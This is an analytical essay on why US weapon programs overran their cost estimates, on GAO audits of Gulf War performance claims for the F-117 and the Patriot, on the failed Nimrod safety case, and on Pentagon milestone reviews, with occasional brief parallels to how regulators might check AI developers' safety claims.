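Government decisions caused more than two-thirds of the cost growth in the 35 major programs that Bolten, Leonard and colleagues examined in *Sources of Weapon System Cost Growth*, a RAND study. The study attributed the rest to errors in estimating and scheduling, financial matters, and miscellaneous causes. According to RAND's summary, most of the government decisions changed the number of weapons, added requirements or altered the schedule. On this account, an official who wanted a better forecast would focus less on the contractor's estimate and more on whether the government was likely to change the program.

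McNicol's breakdown puts most of the blame on the original estimate. He looked at 45 completed programs that the Pentagon approved between 1987 and 2002, when money was short, and whose unit costs grew by an average of 37%. He divided the 37 percentage points as follows:

- about 12 came from program changes, meaning decisions to buy more capability than the baseline specified
- about 21 came from unrealistic baselines
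- at most about 4 came from later failures, such as bad management, and from outside events

McNicol had direct evidence only for the split between program changes and everything else. For nearly 20 years from 1989, Pentagon analysts kept a database that separated the cost of added capability from the cost of what they called "mistakes", which included unrealistic baselines, later failures and outside events. Added capability accounted for about a third of the cost growth, and mistakes accounted for the remaining 25 percentage points or so. McNicol then looked at programs the Pentagon had approved when money was plentiful to divide the mistakes further.

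| Budget at approval | Programs | Growth from mistakes | Growth from program changes | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight, 1970–1980 | 42 | 24% | 14% | 38% |
| Plentiful, 1981–1986 | 35 | 4% | 11% | 14% |
| Tight, 1987–1997 | 46 | 21% | 10% | 31% |

The figures are from an earlier version of the data, so they differ slightly from the average of 37%, and one row does not add up because of rounding. Program changes added about as much cost in good years as in bad, but mistakes added five or six times as much in programs that began when money was tight. McNicol reasoned that programs with plenty of money had little need for an unrealistic baseline, so nearly all of their 4 points must have come from later failures. If later failures were about as common in the lean years, they would also account for 4 of the 25 points there, leaving 21 for unrealistic baselines. That is plausible,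 but because the 21 was found by subtraction, it would be too high if managers made more mistakes when money was short.

The RAND and IDA results differ mainly because they treat changes in the number of weapons differently. Bolten and colleagues counted a change in quantity as a cause of cost growth, and it was one of the main kinds of government decision in their data. McNicol removed this kind of growth by adjusting every program's cost to the original quantity before measuring. The programs also differed. RAND's were of a type and complexity that the Air Force typically manages, and some were still running, whereas McNicol's 45 came from all the services and had all finished.

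The same event can also count as a decision or as a mistake, depending on how far back the researcher looks. If a program office promises 100 aircraft at $50 million each and they turn out to cost $70 million, the service may cut the order to about 70 to stay within the budget. An analyst who looks only at the last step will record a government decision to buy fewer aircraft, while one who asks why the order was cut will find a bad estimate. McNicol (2022), in *Root Causes of Cost Growth in Major Defense Acquisition Programs (Revised)*, acknowledges that it is often hard to tell whether officials changed the quantity for outside reasons or because the program was in trouble. Vague requirements cause similar confusion, since nobody can say for certain whether a new feature was an addition or part of the original promise.

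*Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), which Flyvbjerg, a scholar of large projects, wrote for an inquiry into a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, argues that people mistake the visible causes of an overrun for its root cause. That root cause may be an underestimate made years before costs rise. The warning is useful, but it doesn't apply to every overrun. If a government asks for a better radar partway through a program, the forecaster shouldn't be blamed for the added cost.

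McNicol's 2022 paper also weakens his earlier estimate. Using a statistical model instead of the Pentagon's database, he attributed only 11.7 points of growth in lean-year programs to unrealistic baselines, just under a third of the total, and about 22 points to program changes and later failures together. He saw no basis for preferring one estimate to the other. The model implies that high-priority programs with plentiful funding had baselines almost 17% too high, which is hard to believe, and it leaves about three-quarters of the variation between programs unexplained. McNicol writes in one passage that unrealistic baselines may not be the dominant cause, but in his conclusion he still calls them the largest source.

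Between a third and a little over half of the growth in these programs probably came from baseline estimates that were too low from the start. An official could have removed that part by discounting the estimates. Most of the rest came from officials who later asked for more, so a regulator who held developers responsible for all the growth would be punishing them for the government's choices.

### Tight budgets and low estimates

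The state of the defense budget when the Pentagon approved baselines is the strongest clue to why they were unrealistic. McNicol divided 1965 to 2009 into two cycles, each with a period of tight budgets followed by a period of ample ones. He used three events as turning points: the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and the attacks of September 11, 2001, which loosened budgets, and a deficit-reduction law in 1985, which tightened them.

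| Budget cycle | Approved when money was tight | Approved when money was plentiful |
|---|---|---|
| 1965–1986 | 46% average growth (65 programs) | 18% (35 programs) |
| 1987–2009 | 37% (45 programs) | 2% (11 programs) |

This 46% matches RAND's average only by coincidence. The 2% deserves some caution because it averages only 11 programs, and programs approved between 2003 and 2009 are in the data only if they were finished by 2016, so slow and troubled ones are missing. Still, the first cycle has less of this problem, and when McNicol included unfinished programs, the gap appeared in the Army, the Navy and the Air Force separately. It was small only for programs that several services shared. Schedules followed a similar pattern, as major subsystems slipped by 28% when the defense budget was shrinking and 17% when it was growing.

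The Pentagon's cost estimates for new weapons were much more accurate when money was plentiful than when it was tight, which suggests that competition for funds affected them. Some error is unavoidable because these costs are hard to forecast. But the estimators used the same methods, and their work went through the same reviews, whether budgets were tight or not. If difficulty were the main explanation, the estimates should have been about equally wrong in both cases.

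In McNicol's account, programs within each armed service compete for shares of a fixed five-year sum, months before the Pentagon sends a budget to Congress. A program manager works out, or hears from superiors, how expensive the weapon can appear before it loses its place in the service's plans. If an honest estimate is above that figure, the manager can lower it without changing the weapon. For an aircraft, the manager can assume a lower weight than is likely, because estimators use weight to predict cost. The manager can also plan to buy more aircraft each year than future budgets will probably allow, which makes each one look cheaper, or assume large savings from a new method such as computer-aided design.

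Each assumption is a judgment that a reviewer may find hard to disprove. The true cost emerges only later, often near the end of development, when the weapon already has supporters and the service has spent a lot of money on it.

If this account is right, the services should have less reason to understate the costs of programs whose funding is secure. McNicol tested this by comparing 33 high-priority programs, which he defined as those central to a service's main mission, such as the F-22 fighter, with similar programs that were not. Costs grew by about 16 percentage points less in the high-priority programs. The statistical evidence is only moderately strong, and his definition of priority is crude, but some people had predicted the opposite, reasoning that a service would underprice its most popular programs to free money for the others.

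Not all programs that began in lean years did badly, however. Among those the Pentagon approved after 1969, costs grew by only 15% on average for the 16 that finished before money became plentiful, compared with 45% for the 55 that lasted into a period of plenty. Long programs have more time to go wrong, but McNicol's model suggests that duration alone doesn't explain the difference. Programs added nearly four percentage points of cost growth for each year when money was plentiful and less than one for each lean year.

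He offers two explanations. Some programs had been underfunded from the start, and bigger budgets let them pay for what they had promised. The cost of SBIRS-High, a missile-warning satellite system, rose steeply after 2003 because its baseline had been unrealistic, and the government paid more for the capability it had originally ordered. Other programs began as modest designs and gained features when the service could afford them. A military broadcasting system, for instance, moved to internet technology in 2002 and received extra funds during the Iraq war.

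The first explanation implies that some of the 16 programs with low cost growth may have delivered less than they promised. An underfunded program that received no extra money would have had to do so, and its cost figures would not show the shortfall. Low cost growth is therefore reassuring only if the weapon also performs as its baseline specified.

### Honest optimism or deliberate understatement

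Optimism alone does not easily explain a swing of 28 to 35 points between lean and plentiful years, because people who sincerely expect their projects to go well should expect it in plentiful years too. Flyvbjerg similarly argues that, in projects generally, deliberate misrepresentation explains more where political and organizational pressure is high and very little where it is absent. Program offices were under the most pressure in lean years, when the errors were also largest.

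This evidence still does not prove that anyone lied, because a manager whose career depends on a program may come to believe its optimistic assumptions. McNicol's statistics cannot distinguish a manager who knowingly picked a false aircraft weight from one who convinced himself it was right. His description of how managers shade estimates is informed testimony rather than measurement, and it draws partly on his years overseeing cost reviews at the Pentagon.

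The pattern could arise, at least in part, without bias. Suppose a service is considering ten equally useful programs that will each really cost $10 billion, and honest estimators produce figures spread evenly from $8 billion to $12 billion. If the service can afford to start all ten, the errors roughly cancel out. If it can afford only three and picks those with the lowest estimates, they will overrun by an average of nearly 20%. Lean budgets would then lead to large overruns because the service would be choosing the programs that estimators happened to underprice. The Pentagon did start fewer programs in lean years, 6.3 a year against 8.5, but nobody has published how many candidates it turned away, which is needed to work out how much of the gap this kind of selection could explain.

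Asking forecasters has not settled how much of their error comes from deliberate misrepresentation and how much from optimism. Flyvbjerg's *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) reports that when researchers ask forecasters why their figures were wrong, they mention deliberate misrepresentation along with changes of scope, complexity, bad weather and other familiar problems, but do not name optimism as a main cause. Misrepresentation is more embarrassing to admit than optimism, so their admission is some evidence that it happens. But psychologists would expect optimists to be unaware of their optimism, so we can infer little about how common it is from its absence in the answers.

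Better evidence would come from what people knew at the time they made the estimate. An investigator could look for:

- an internal forecast that was higher than the one the office submitted
- instructions from a superior to reach a particular total
- an assumption that changed shortly before a funding decision, with no new engineering data to justify it
- errors that were larger in the figures outsiders could not easily check

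An honest optimist would bet on their cost estimate and use it for private planning, while someone deliberately understating costs will probably keep a more realistic number for internal use. Telling them apart requires internal records, which are missing from the public reports that most of the cost studies rely on. Similarly, if an AI company assured a regulator that its safeguards were strong, the regulator would need to see what the company's own testers had told management beforehand to find out whether the company was mistaken or dishonest.

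In the weapons programs, the fault often lay with the government. Government program managers chose the assumptions, and officials approved the baselines. GAO's June report describes a budget process that requires the Pentagon to secure money years ahead, before anyone fully understands a program, and that rewards officials for signing large contracts quickly so that another program does not take the funds. McNicol examined 55 completed and unfinished programs whose unit costs had grown by at least half. In 14 of them, he traced a significant part of the trouble to policies that senior officials had imposed, such as requiring contractors to commit to a price for development and production together.

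Senior officials had some respectable reasons for accepting low estimates. When budgets were tight, the alternatives were unattractive: they could cancel programs, delay them, buy fewer weapons each year or settle for less capable ones. Approving an optimistic baseline kept a program alive until the budget improved. Some officials also thought the practice did little harm. In McNicol's comparison, the contract is for a Cadillac and the budget is for a Chevrolet, but the Cadillac costs about the same in the end whether or not anyone admits its price at the start.

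McNicol thinks this underestimates the damage. When a program costs more than promised, the Pentagon usually pays the difference by slowing other purchases, which raises their unit costs. The only published estimate of this added cost is 2% to 8% across all major programs, much less than the headline overruns. But the president, the defense secretary and Congress also lose control over what the military buys. Once a service has spent years developing a weapon, they find it hard to refuse the extra money, even if they would have chosen something else had they known the price.

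## How contractors' performance and safety claims compared with results in use

An auditor can check a promise about cost against the accounts, but a promise about how well a weapon fights may go untested until there is a war. The 1991 Gulf War tested many such promises at once, because the US military flew nearly every type of combat aircraft it owned in a 43-day air campaign against Iraq. The Pentagon and the manufacturers then made confident statements about the results, and members of Congress asked GAO to check them.

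### GAO's audit of the air campaign

GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), the public version of a secret report finished a year earlier, compared manufacturers' statements with wartime records for nine types of aircraft and the main bombs and missiles. The statements came from annual reports, brochures, briefings and trade-press advertisements. Auditors combined the Air Force's record of which aircraft had dropped what on each target with the Defense Intelligence Agency's damage assessments. They also interviewed more than 100 pilots.

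The intelligence agency had assessed the damage to only 357 of the 862 strategic targets for which GAO had strike data. Several types of aircraft often bombed a target before anyone looked at the damage, so GAO usually could not tell which weapon had caused it. GAO left out the A-10's strikes because the records for that aircraft were so contradictory. GAO could therefore check many claims about what a weapon was able to do, but few about how much it had destroyed.

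| Manufacturer and product | Claim | What GAO found |
|---|---|---|
| General Dynamics, F-16 fighter | Performs any mission "no matter what the weather" | Clouds, haze, smoke and dust impaired its guided weapons or made them unusable |
| Texas Instruments, Paveway III bomb guidance | "One target, one bomb" | Pilots dropped an average of four bombs on each of 20 sampled targets |
| Texas Instruments, Paveway bombs | Made up 5% of bombs and missiles but destroyed nearly 50% of targets | Nobody had collected the data needed to work this out |
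| Lockheed, F-117 stealth aircraft | Struck 37 important targets on the first night and collapsed Iraq's air defenses | Pilots reported hits on 21 of the 37, and Iraq's air defenses kept working for days |
| Lockheed, F-117 | Under 2.5% of the coalition's tactical aircraft attacked 31% of first-day targets | The 2.5% came from a total that included aircraft unable to drop bombs |

GAO found that every manufacturer it examined had made statements that the data did not fully support. But GAO chose which statements to examine, so the table cannot show what share of all the manufacturers' claims were exaggerated. Some of the claims were defensible if read literally. For example, an F-16 could attack in bad weather, but only with less accurate unguided bombs.

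The slogan "one target, one bomb" was easier to test. GAO picked 20 bridges, bunkers, aircraft shelters and similar targets that each had a single aimpoint. Pilots had dropped at least two bombs on each target, and ten on one of them. Not every target needed that many. At one Iraqi airfield, at least seven bombs hit a bunker although the third and fourth had already done the required damage, because planners had incomplete information about the earlier strikes. The Pentagon replied that bunkers and bridges typically need more than one bomb even when the first hits directly. That is a reasonable defense of the bombs, but it also means that the slogan was wrong for such targets.

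The Pentagon's own claims were little more reliable. It told Congress that the Tomahawk cruise missile had a "launching system success rate" of 98%. That figure matches the share of launched missiles that reached cruising flight, 282 of 288, and doesn't measure how many hit their targets. The Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated in April 1991 that 85% had. Analysts who later studied 230 of the missiles concluded that about as many had failed to reach their targets as had hit them. Others arrived but missed, so the true hit rate was probably below half, though the government kept the exact figure secret.

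GAO concluded that the manufacturers' statements were not appreciably less accurate than many made by Pentagon officials. Some companies admitted they had little information and had relied on hearsay. An official's endorsement therefore adds little to a developer's claim unless the official has separate evidence.

### The F-117's hit rate

In its report to Congress on the war, the Pentagon said that F-117s had dropped 2,040 bombs and that 1,634 of them, or 80%, had hit. Lockheed called this accuracy "unprecedented".

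Analysts in the F-117 unit had judged most hits from video that the aircraft recorded. GAO examined the unit's database, which credited 1,677 hits, slightly more than the Pentagon's total, and found these problems:

- for 360 hits, analysts had recorded a distance by which the bomb missed its aimpoint
- 96 had no video, so the unit had relied on the pilot's account
- 69 had faulty video or video that did not show the impact
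- 49 had remarks that contradicted the hit, for example that the bomb was a dud or had struck the wrong bunker

Some hits had more than one problem. Counting each hit once, 535 hits, or 32%, lacked support or conflicted with other data. If all of those were misses, the hit rate would fall from 80% to about 55%.

The Pentagon's rate also covered only the bombs that pilots dropped. The Air Force had planned 2,271 F-117 strikes, but pilots dropped nothing on 569 of them, in 412 cases because of the weather. They therefore dropped bombs on 75% of planned strikes. GAO multiplied this figure by the hit rate to estimate the chance that a planned strike would hit its target.

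| What is counted | All reported hits accepted | All doubtful hits rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs dropped | 80% | 55% |
| Planned strikes (75% of the figure above) | 60% | 41% |

The multiplication is slightly imprecise because some strikes used two bombs, but strikes averaged close to one bomb on the targets for which GAO gives a figure.

Much of the gap between the Pentagon's 80% and GAO's range of 41% to 60% comes from the choice of denominator. Counting planned strikes instead of bombs dropped lowers the rate to 60% even if every reported hit was real. The further drop to 41% depends on the doubtful hits. An engineer who wants to know how well the bombs steer needs the rate per bomb dropped, while a commander deciding how many aircraft to send needs to allow for those that will turn back. Congress needed both figures because it was deciding what to buy.

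The Pentagon conceded to GAO that the new figure "corrects exaggerated information". It then argued that two out of every five bombs delivered had been on target, and that this was still a huge advance in accuracy. The reply again confused the denominators, because the figure of roughly two in five applies to planned strikes, not bombs delivered. More than half of the bombs dropped had hit, even on GAO's most pessimistic assumption.

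That assumption was probably too harsh. Half of the 360 hits with a recorded miss distance landed within about five meters of the aimpoint, close enough to destroy many targets. Counting those as hits would raise GAO's lower figure from 41% to about 47%. But the unit had also counted a bomb that landed 164 meters away as a hit.

The unit relaxed its definition of a hit during the war. In peacetime training, it treated a bomb that landed more than three feet from the aimpoint as a gross error, and a bomb without video as a miss. In the war, it counted as a hit any bomb that had probably hurt the enemy, even one that missed its bunker and struck another nearby. The Air Force meanwhile told the public that a bomb that hit the right building in the wrong spot counted as a miss.

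When a developer reports a percentage, a regulator can ask what it is a percentage of and what counted as success. For instance, Anthropic's claim that its new filter blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases doesn't cover attackers who use other techniques.

### Whether the audit was fair

Frederick Frostic, a Pentagon official, called GAO's analysis overly simplistic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study*. His main reason, The Spokesman-Review reported, was that the more complex weapons had faced the toughest defenses and so could not be compared with older ones.

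The Air Force's supporters had already attacked a summary that GAO released in 1996. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud* (1996), Paul Kaminski, the Pentagon's head of weapons buying, objected that GAO had averaged together all the strikes made between two damage assessments. An early attack on well-defended targets would count the same as a later attack on weakened ones. The magazine also put the average at 2.2 guided weapons per target destroyed, compared with 9,000 bombs in the Second World War and 176 in Vietnam.

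These objections apply strongly to GAO's comparisons between aircraft. GAO calculated that the F-111F, an older bomber, took part in 3.2 fully successful attacks on targets for every one that fell short, compared with 1.4 for the F-117. But the two aircraft attacked different targets, other aircraft often attacked the same targets, and many of the targets had no damage assessment.

GAO also compared the F-117 and the F-111F on 49 targets that both had bombed. The F-111F still had the higher hit rate, with hits on 85% of its strikes compared with 80% for the F-117. But the F-111F dropped about two bombs per strike, and its unit recorded a hit if at least one struck the target. Two bombs that each had a 61% chance of hitting would produce the same 85%. The F-117 may well have been the more accurate aircraft, and GAO acknowledged that its data could not show which one was.

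The objections weaken GAO's check of the manufacturers' claims much less. GAO did not need to compare one aircraft with another to check whether an aircraft could use its guided weapons in cloud, or whether one bomb was enough for a bunker. Tough defenses do not explain the fall from 80% to 60% either, because enemy fire did not stop any F-117 from releasing its bombs.

The war was also an easy test in many ways. The coalition had almost six months to prepare, and Iraq barely opposed it in the air. Low cloud covers Baghdad about 9% of the time on average, compared with 33% at a US air base in South Korea. The weather in 1991 was worse than usual for Iraq, but F-117s might still have had to abandon more strikes in a cloudier place.

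A government that discounts an exaggerated claim may still have good reason to buy the product. Even by its lower estimate, GAO considered the F-117 highly effective, and it thought the war was perhaps the most successful that the United States had fought in the 20th century.

### The Patriot missile

The claims about the Patriot, which US forces fired at Iraq's Scud missiles, were bolder and rested on weaker evidence. According to Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?*, General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition forces, once said that it had stopped 33 Scuds out of 33, and President George H. W. Bush claimed 41 out of 42. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System* traces the official figure's fall from 100% during the war to 96%, 80%, 70% and finally 52%. By April 1992 the Army had high confidence only that Patriots had destroyed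 25% of the warheads they targeted.

The Patriot's design helps explain the early mistakes. The missile explodes near its target and sprays fragments, so crews and television viewers saw a flash in the sky whether or not the fragments hit anything. The system's computer reported a "probable kill" if the missile exploded where the computer calculated the target should be. The Army acknowledged that the computer could report this even when the missile exploded at up to six times the maximum distance for a likely kill. Iraq's Scuds also tended to break up as they fell, and crews fired at least 45% of their Patriots at debris or false targets.

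The Army said the Patriot had passed all its engineering tests against missiles. But its designers had built it to stop slower missiles than it faced in combat. A House committee called for more realistic tests.

Richard Davis, a GAO director, told Congress that the Army's 70% figure had two main sources (Davis 1992, *Operation Desert Storm*). One was a spreadsheet that an Army office had compiled largely from telephone calls. In several entries, crews had reported destroying more warheads than Iraq had launched missiles. The official in charge told GAO that he had never intended the spreadsheet for analyzing performance.

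The other source was a laboratory's draft report on ground damage, which covered about a third of the engagements in Saudi Arabia. It relied on one engineer who spent 24 days there and visited the impact sites days or weeks later. The engineer assumed that a Patriot had destroyed the warhead unless someone had found damage, although some units had not looked for any.

The Army then revised its assessment with a small team that included staff from Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer. It had also paid Raytheon $520,000 to analyze the missile's performance. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) reviewed the engagements in which the Army was most confident of success. It found strong evidence of success, such as a Scud recovered with Patriot fragments in it, in about 9% of all engagements. It found weaker evidence, such as radar data showing that the Patriot had come close, in another 16%. Patriots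 engaged about 47 Scuds, so there was strong evidence of roughly four successes and weaker evidence of seven or eight more.

GAO could not determine whether the Patriot had failed in the other cases, because nobody had collected the necessary data. It could explain one failure with confidence, in which a Scud killed 28 Americans at a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) attributes this failure to a software error that grew worse the longer the system ran. After more than 100 hours of continuous operation, the Patriot's radar was searching for the Scud in the wrong place.

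Two outside scientists, Theodore Postol and George Lewis of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied television footage of about half the engagements and found no convincing evidence that a Patriot had destroyed any warhead, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed*. Postol told Congress that most of the Patriots on the tapes had missed by hundreds of meters.

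Peter Zimmerman, a physicist who defended the Patriot with charts and tapes prepared by Raytheon, replied that a Scud travels about 35 meters between two frames of video. A successful interception could therefore look like a late explosion behind the target. The distance traveled between frames could explain an apparent miss of tens of meters but not, on its own, one of hundreds. However, experts whom auditors consulted for GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* judged the tapes inadequate as proof.

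Charles Zraket, a former head of the research organization MITRE, defended the Patriot on different grounds, arguing that more than 30 Scuds had fallen in inhabited areas of Israel and a similar number in Saudi Arabia without the devastation their warheads should have caused. The House committee noted in response that some Scuds that no Patriot had engaged also failed to explode, so a dud warhead did not prove an interception.

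The argument was still going on eight years after the war. *Technical debate over Patriot performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviewed the Army's studies and the video analysis and found the Army's scores in "absolute contradiction" with competing evidence. *Response to Science & Global Security Article* (Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman, 1999) disputed that review. The Army's claim of 70% never had adequate support, but the evidence does not establish the true rate. Officials could have avoided much of this dispute by deciding before the war what would count as an interception and arranging to record it.

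### The Nimrod safety case

One well-documented failure of a military safety claim comes from Britain. In April 2001, work began on a safety case for the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft the Royal Air Force had flown for about 30 years. BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, prepared the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team prepared the third. QinetiQ, a defense technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. In September 2006, about 18 months after the work ended, a Nimrod caught fire in midair over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died.

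Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation lawyer, led a government review of the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230 and published it in 2009. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints his conclusion that the aircraft's safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who prepared it had missed serious fire risks from a duct and from a modification that let the aircraft refuel in flight, design flaws that had gone unnoticed for years. Haddon-Cave judged that careful work would have found them and prevented the loss.

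He found that those involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for so long, so writing the safety case became "essentially a paperwork and 'tickbox' exercise" (quoted in Bruxelles2, 2009). People who already believe an aircraft is safe will look for evidence that supports their belief and have little reason to search for ways it could catch fire.

The checks on the work did not correct this. Haddon-Cave held QinetiQ, the independent adviser, partly responsible, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The ministry, as BAE's customer, needed to judge the argument critically, but its own team had written part of it. The Independent reported that he named ten people who had contributed to the failure: five from the ministry, three from BAE and two from QinetiQ. Involving three organizations gave little protection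 because they all assumed the aircraft was safe.

BAE responded that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. If so, we can be less sure that a better safety case would have saved the aircraft. But that would not excuse the errors in the safety case, which a careful reader could have found without an accident.

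Haddon-Cave wanted to keep using safety cases. According to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, he proposed calling them "Risk Cases" and making them short, easy to understand and proportionate to the danger. A shorter document is easier to check, and the new name might encourage writers to look for risks instead of arguing that there are none. Frontier developers that hope to write safety cases for AI could repeat the mistake made in the Nimrod safety case by treating the absence of a disaster so far as proof that a model is safe.

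### Why safety claims are harder to audit

Safety claims are harder to check against results than cost or performance claims. They usually concern something that should almost never happen, so even years of use may provide little evidence. An analyst can audit a cost promise by comparing the promised figure with the final one, after some adjustments. GAO had about 2,000 bombs from a six-week campaign to examine when it audited the F-117's hit rate.

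Suppose a manufacturer claims that an aircraft will have less than one fatal fire per million flights, and the fleet then makes 10,000 flights without a fire. That record would give 95% confidence only that the risk is below about three in 10,000, which is 300 times the level claimed. Confirming the claim with the same confidence would take about three million flights without a fire. The calculation assumes that the risk stays constant. But aircraft wear with age, and engineers modify them, as they did when they fitted the Nimrod for refueling in flight, so earlier flights become a weaker guide to later ones.

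An accident may not show whether a safety claim was right either. One fire can happen even when the risk is very low, and it may destroy the evidence of its own cause. An auditor therefore has to judge whether the safety argument covers the right dangers, whether its evidence is good enough and whether anyone fixed the problems it identified. Competent reviewers can disagree about all of these, and the most serious omission may be a danger that none of them has thought of.

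Hindsight makes it hard to tell how well such reviews work. Haddon-Cave knew that the aircraft had burned, so he knew which parts of the safety case to examine most closely. A fairer test would be to give reviewers safety cases for several aircraft, some with known faults, without telling them which, and count how many of the faults they found.

There is also much less evidence about safety claims than about cost claims. McNicol measured cost growth in 156 completed programs, including those that went well. The Nimrod review is a detailed study of one safety case, and the government ordered it because an aircraft had crashed. It cannot show how many other safety cases have similar faults, or how often an aircraft with a poor safety case flies for decades without an accident. Officials can use the cost studies to estimate how much to add to a contractor's price, but the Nimrod review gives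 them no figure for discounting a claim that a system is safe.

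## Reviews and independent estimates before money is committed

An audit after a war or a crash comes too late to help officials decide whether to pay for a weapon. Since the 1960s the Pentagon has tried to test promises earlier, at milestone reviews before full development and production begin. It has changed the rules for these reviews often enough that researchers can compare how costs changed under different versions.

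### What Packard changed

Robert McNamara, defense secretary for most of the 1960s, introduced the first regular reviews in 1964. As McNicol describes the system, a military service proposed a weapon, and McNamara's staff checked the proposal. The service then had up to six months to prepare a contract, usually with at least two companies competing. If McNamara approved, one company won a contract to develop and produce the weapon, often with some maintenance included, at prices fixed before development began. The Pentagon called this total package procurement. The rules required no further review after the company won the contract.

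In July 1969 David Packard, the new deputy defense secretary, kept the idea of reviews but changed what they covered. Under his system a program went through these steps:

1. The service studied what it needed. It did not need approval for this.
2. Officials in the defense secretary's office decided whether the program could start proving its main technologies. Packard added this stage under the slogan "fly before you buy". Programs did not always have to build a prototype, but they had to reduce the technical risks.
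3. At a second review, officials decided whether the program could enter full development, and they set its goals for cost, schedule and performance.
4. At a third review, usually several years later, they decided whether full production could begin.

Between reviews, the services ran their own programs as long as they stayed within the goals. A new council of senior officials advised on each decision, and the Pentagon's comptroller withheld money for any stage a program had not been approved to enter.

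Packard also banned total package procurement and discouraged fixed-price contracts that covered only development. Companies usually earn more from production than from development. Once the Pentagon approved the two separately, a contractor had to finish development to the reviewers' satisfaction before it could make the larger profit from production.

The reviewers worked for the defense secretary and had no program of their own to protect, so they could criticize a program without contradicting their own organization's position. McNicol does not suggest that they understood the technology better than the services did. AI regulators could have the same freedom to criticize.

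Congress has since weakened this arrangement. A 2015 law moved most of the later milestone decisions to the services, unless the defense secretary chooses to keep them. McNicol's data end with programs approved in 2009, so they cannot show whether the law affected costs.

### The effect on cost growth

McNicol, Tate and colleagues (2016), in *Further Evidence on the Effect of Acquisition Policy and Process*, tested whether the reforms reduced overruns. They compared 119 programs that the Pentagon had approved for full development when money was tight, so that differences between good and bad budget years would not distort the results. They grouped the programs by the review system in force at approval and measured growth in the average production cost per weapon, adjusted for inflation and changes in quantity. They called an overrun extreme if this cost grew by at least 143%, to nearly two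 and a half times what the program had promised.

| Approved in (fiscal years) | Review system | Programs | Average growth | Extreme overruns | Average without extreme overruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1964–1969 | McNamara's | 16 | 90% | 3 | 47% |
| 1970–1980 | Packard's | 49 | 36% | 0 | 36% |
| 1987–1989 | Packard's, revised | 10 | 42% | 1 | 29% |
| 1990–1993 | Packard's, under a new board | 11 | 35% | 0 | 35% |
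| 1994–2000 | Relaxed | 27 | 78% | 7 | 18% |
| 2001–2002 | Partly restored | 6 | 113% | 1 | 40% |

Average cost growth fell from 90% to 36% after Packard's reforms. It rose to 78% in the late 1990s, when the Pentagon cut its oversight staff, gave contractors more responsibility and became more tolerant of rising costs. Three of the 16 programs approved before the reforms had extreme overruns, compared with one of 70 under the reformed reviews and seven of 27 in the late 1990s.

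Most of the improvement came from preventing extreme cases. Leaving out the three worst programs lowers the 1960s average overrun from 90% to 47%, so they account for about four-fifths of the gap between the 1960s and the 1970s. The other 11 points could easily be due to chance. Reviews of this kind seem to prevent extreme overruns but do little to correct ordinary optimism. Programs that passed one in the 1970s still cost about a third more than promised, on average, so officials would have needed to discount the estimates even after the review.

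The late 1990s show the same pattern in reverse. Seven programs produced about four-fifths of the growth behind the 78% average, and the other 20 grew by only 18%, less than programs in the 1970s. The government had to pay for all 27, and nobody knew at the start which seven would go wrong, which weakens the otherwise reasonable argument that the other 20 support lighter oversight.

McNicol and colleagues could not tell how the reviews prevented extreme overruns. Reviewers may have made programs change their plans, or the services may have stopped proposing the riskiest programs because they knew reviewers would examine them. If the second explanation is right, a review can work without rejecting anything, so counting rejections would underestimate its value.

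### Weaknesses in the evidence

The comparison depends heavily on 16 programs from the 1960s. If the reforms had done nothing, chance alone would produce a difference in average cost growth this large about 6% of the time. The evidence on extreme overruns is stronger, with a corresponding figure of about 2%, but McNicol and colleagues admit that their 143% threshold is arbitrary and that they chose it because it "proves to be useful". Choosing a threshold after seeing the data can make a pattern look clearer than it is. At a threshold of 100%, the pattern is similar but weaker. Costs at least doubled in five of the 16 programs before the reforms, nine of the 70 under them and seven of the 27 during the relaxation.

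McNicol and colleagues also had to redo the paper. The first version, released in June 2016, used data from another organization's 1996 study. That organization had withdrawn some of the data because the figures measured growth from the wrong baseline or covered programs that the Pentagon had cancelled before production. Years later, it mistakenly put the uncorrected study on its website. After it told McNicol and colleagues about the error, they removed the faulty data and recalculated everything. Their main findings did not change.

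McNicol reports that earlier researchers disagreed about Packard's reforms. A RAND team concluded in 1979 that the reforms had reduced growth in unit costs, and two IDA researchers concluded the opposite a year later. In 1993 another RAND team argued that the apparent benefit disappeared after accounting for how long programs lasted. McNicol's own data do not fit that explanation, because programs approved in the 1970s lasted about two years longer on average than those from the 1960s, which should have made their overruns larger.

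In McNicol's 2018 study, which counted only finished programs and included development costs, average cost growth also halved after Packard's reforms. It stayed between 31% and 40% for every later group of programs approved in lean years. On this evidence, the many later reforms had no measurable further effect.

The increase in the late 1990s also disappeared, because the 19 finished programs from those years averaged 31% cost growth. But another 11 programs approved in the same period were still running, and their costs had already grown by an average of 110%. Including them would raise the average to 60%. Counting only finished programs leaves out many of those in the most trouble, so 31% probably understates cost growth under the relaxed system.

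### Contract terms and lighter rules

Contract terms may explain much of the apparent effect of reviews. McNicol identified ten finished programs that used total package contracts, and nine of them overran by at least half. Three of the ten date from the mid-1980s, after the Pentagon had dropped Packard's ban from its written policy. Their costs grew by 57%, 70% and 123%, against an average of 12% for 26 other programs that the Pentagon approved in the same well-funded years. All of these programs went through much the same reviews, so the contracts probably caused some of the cost growth.

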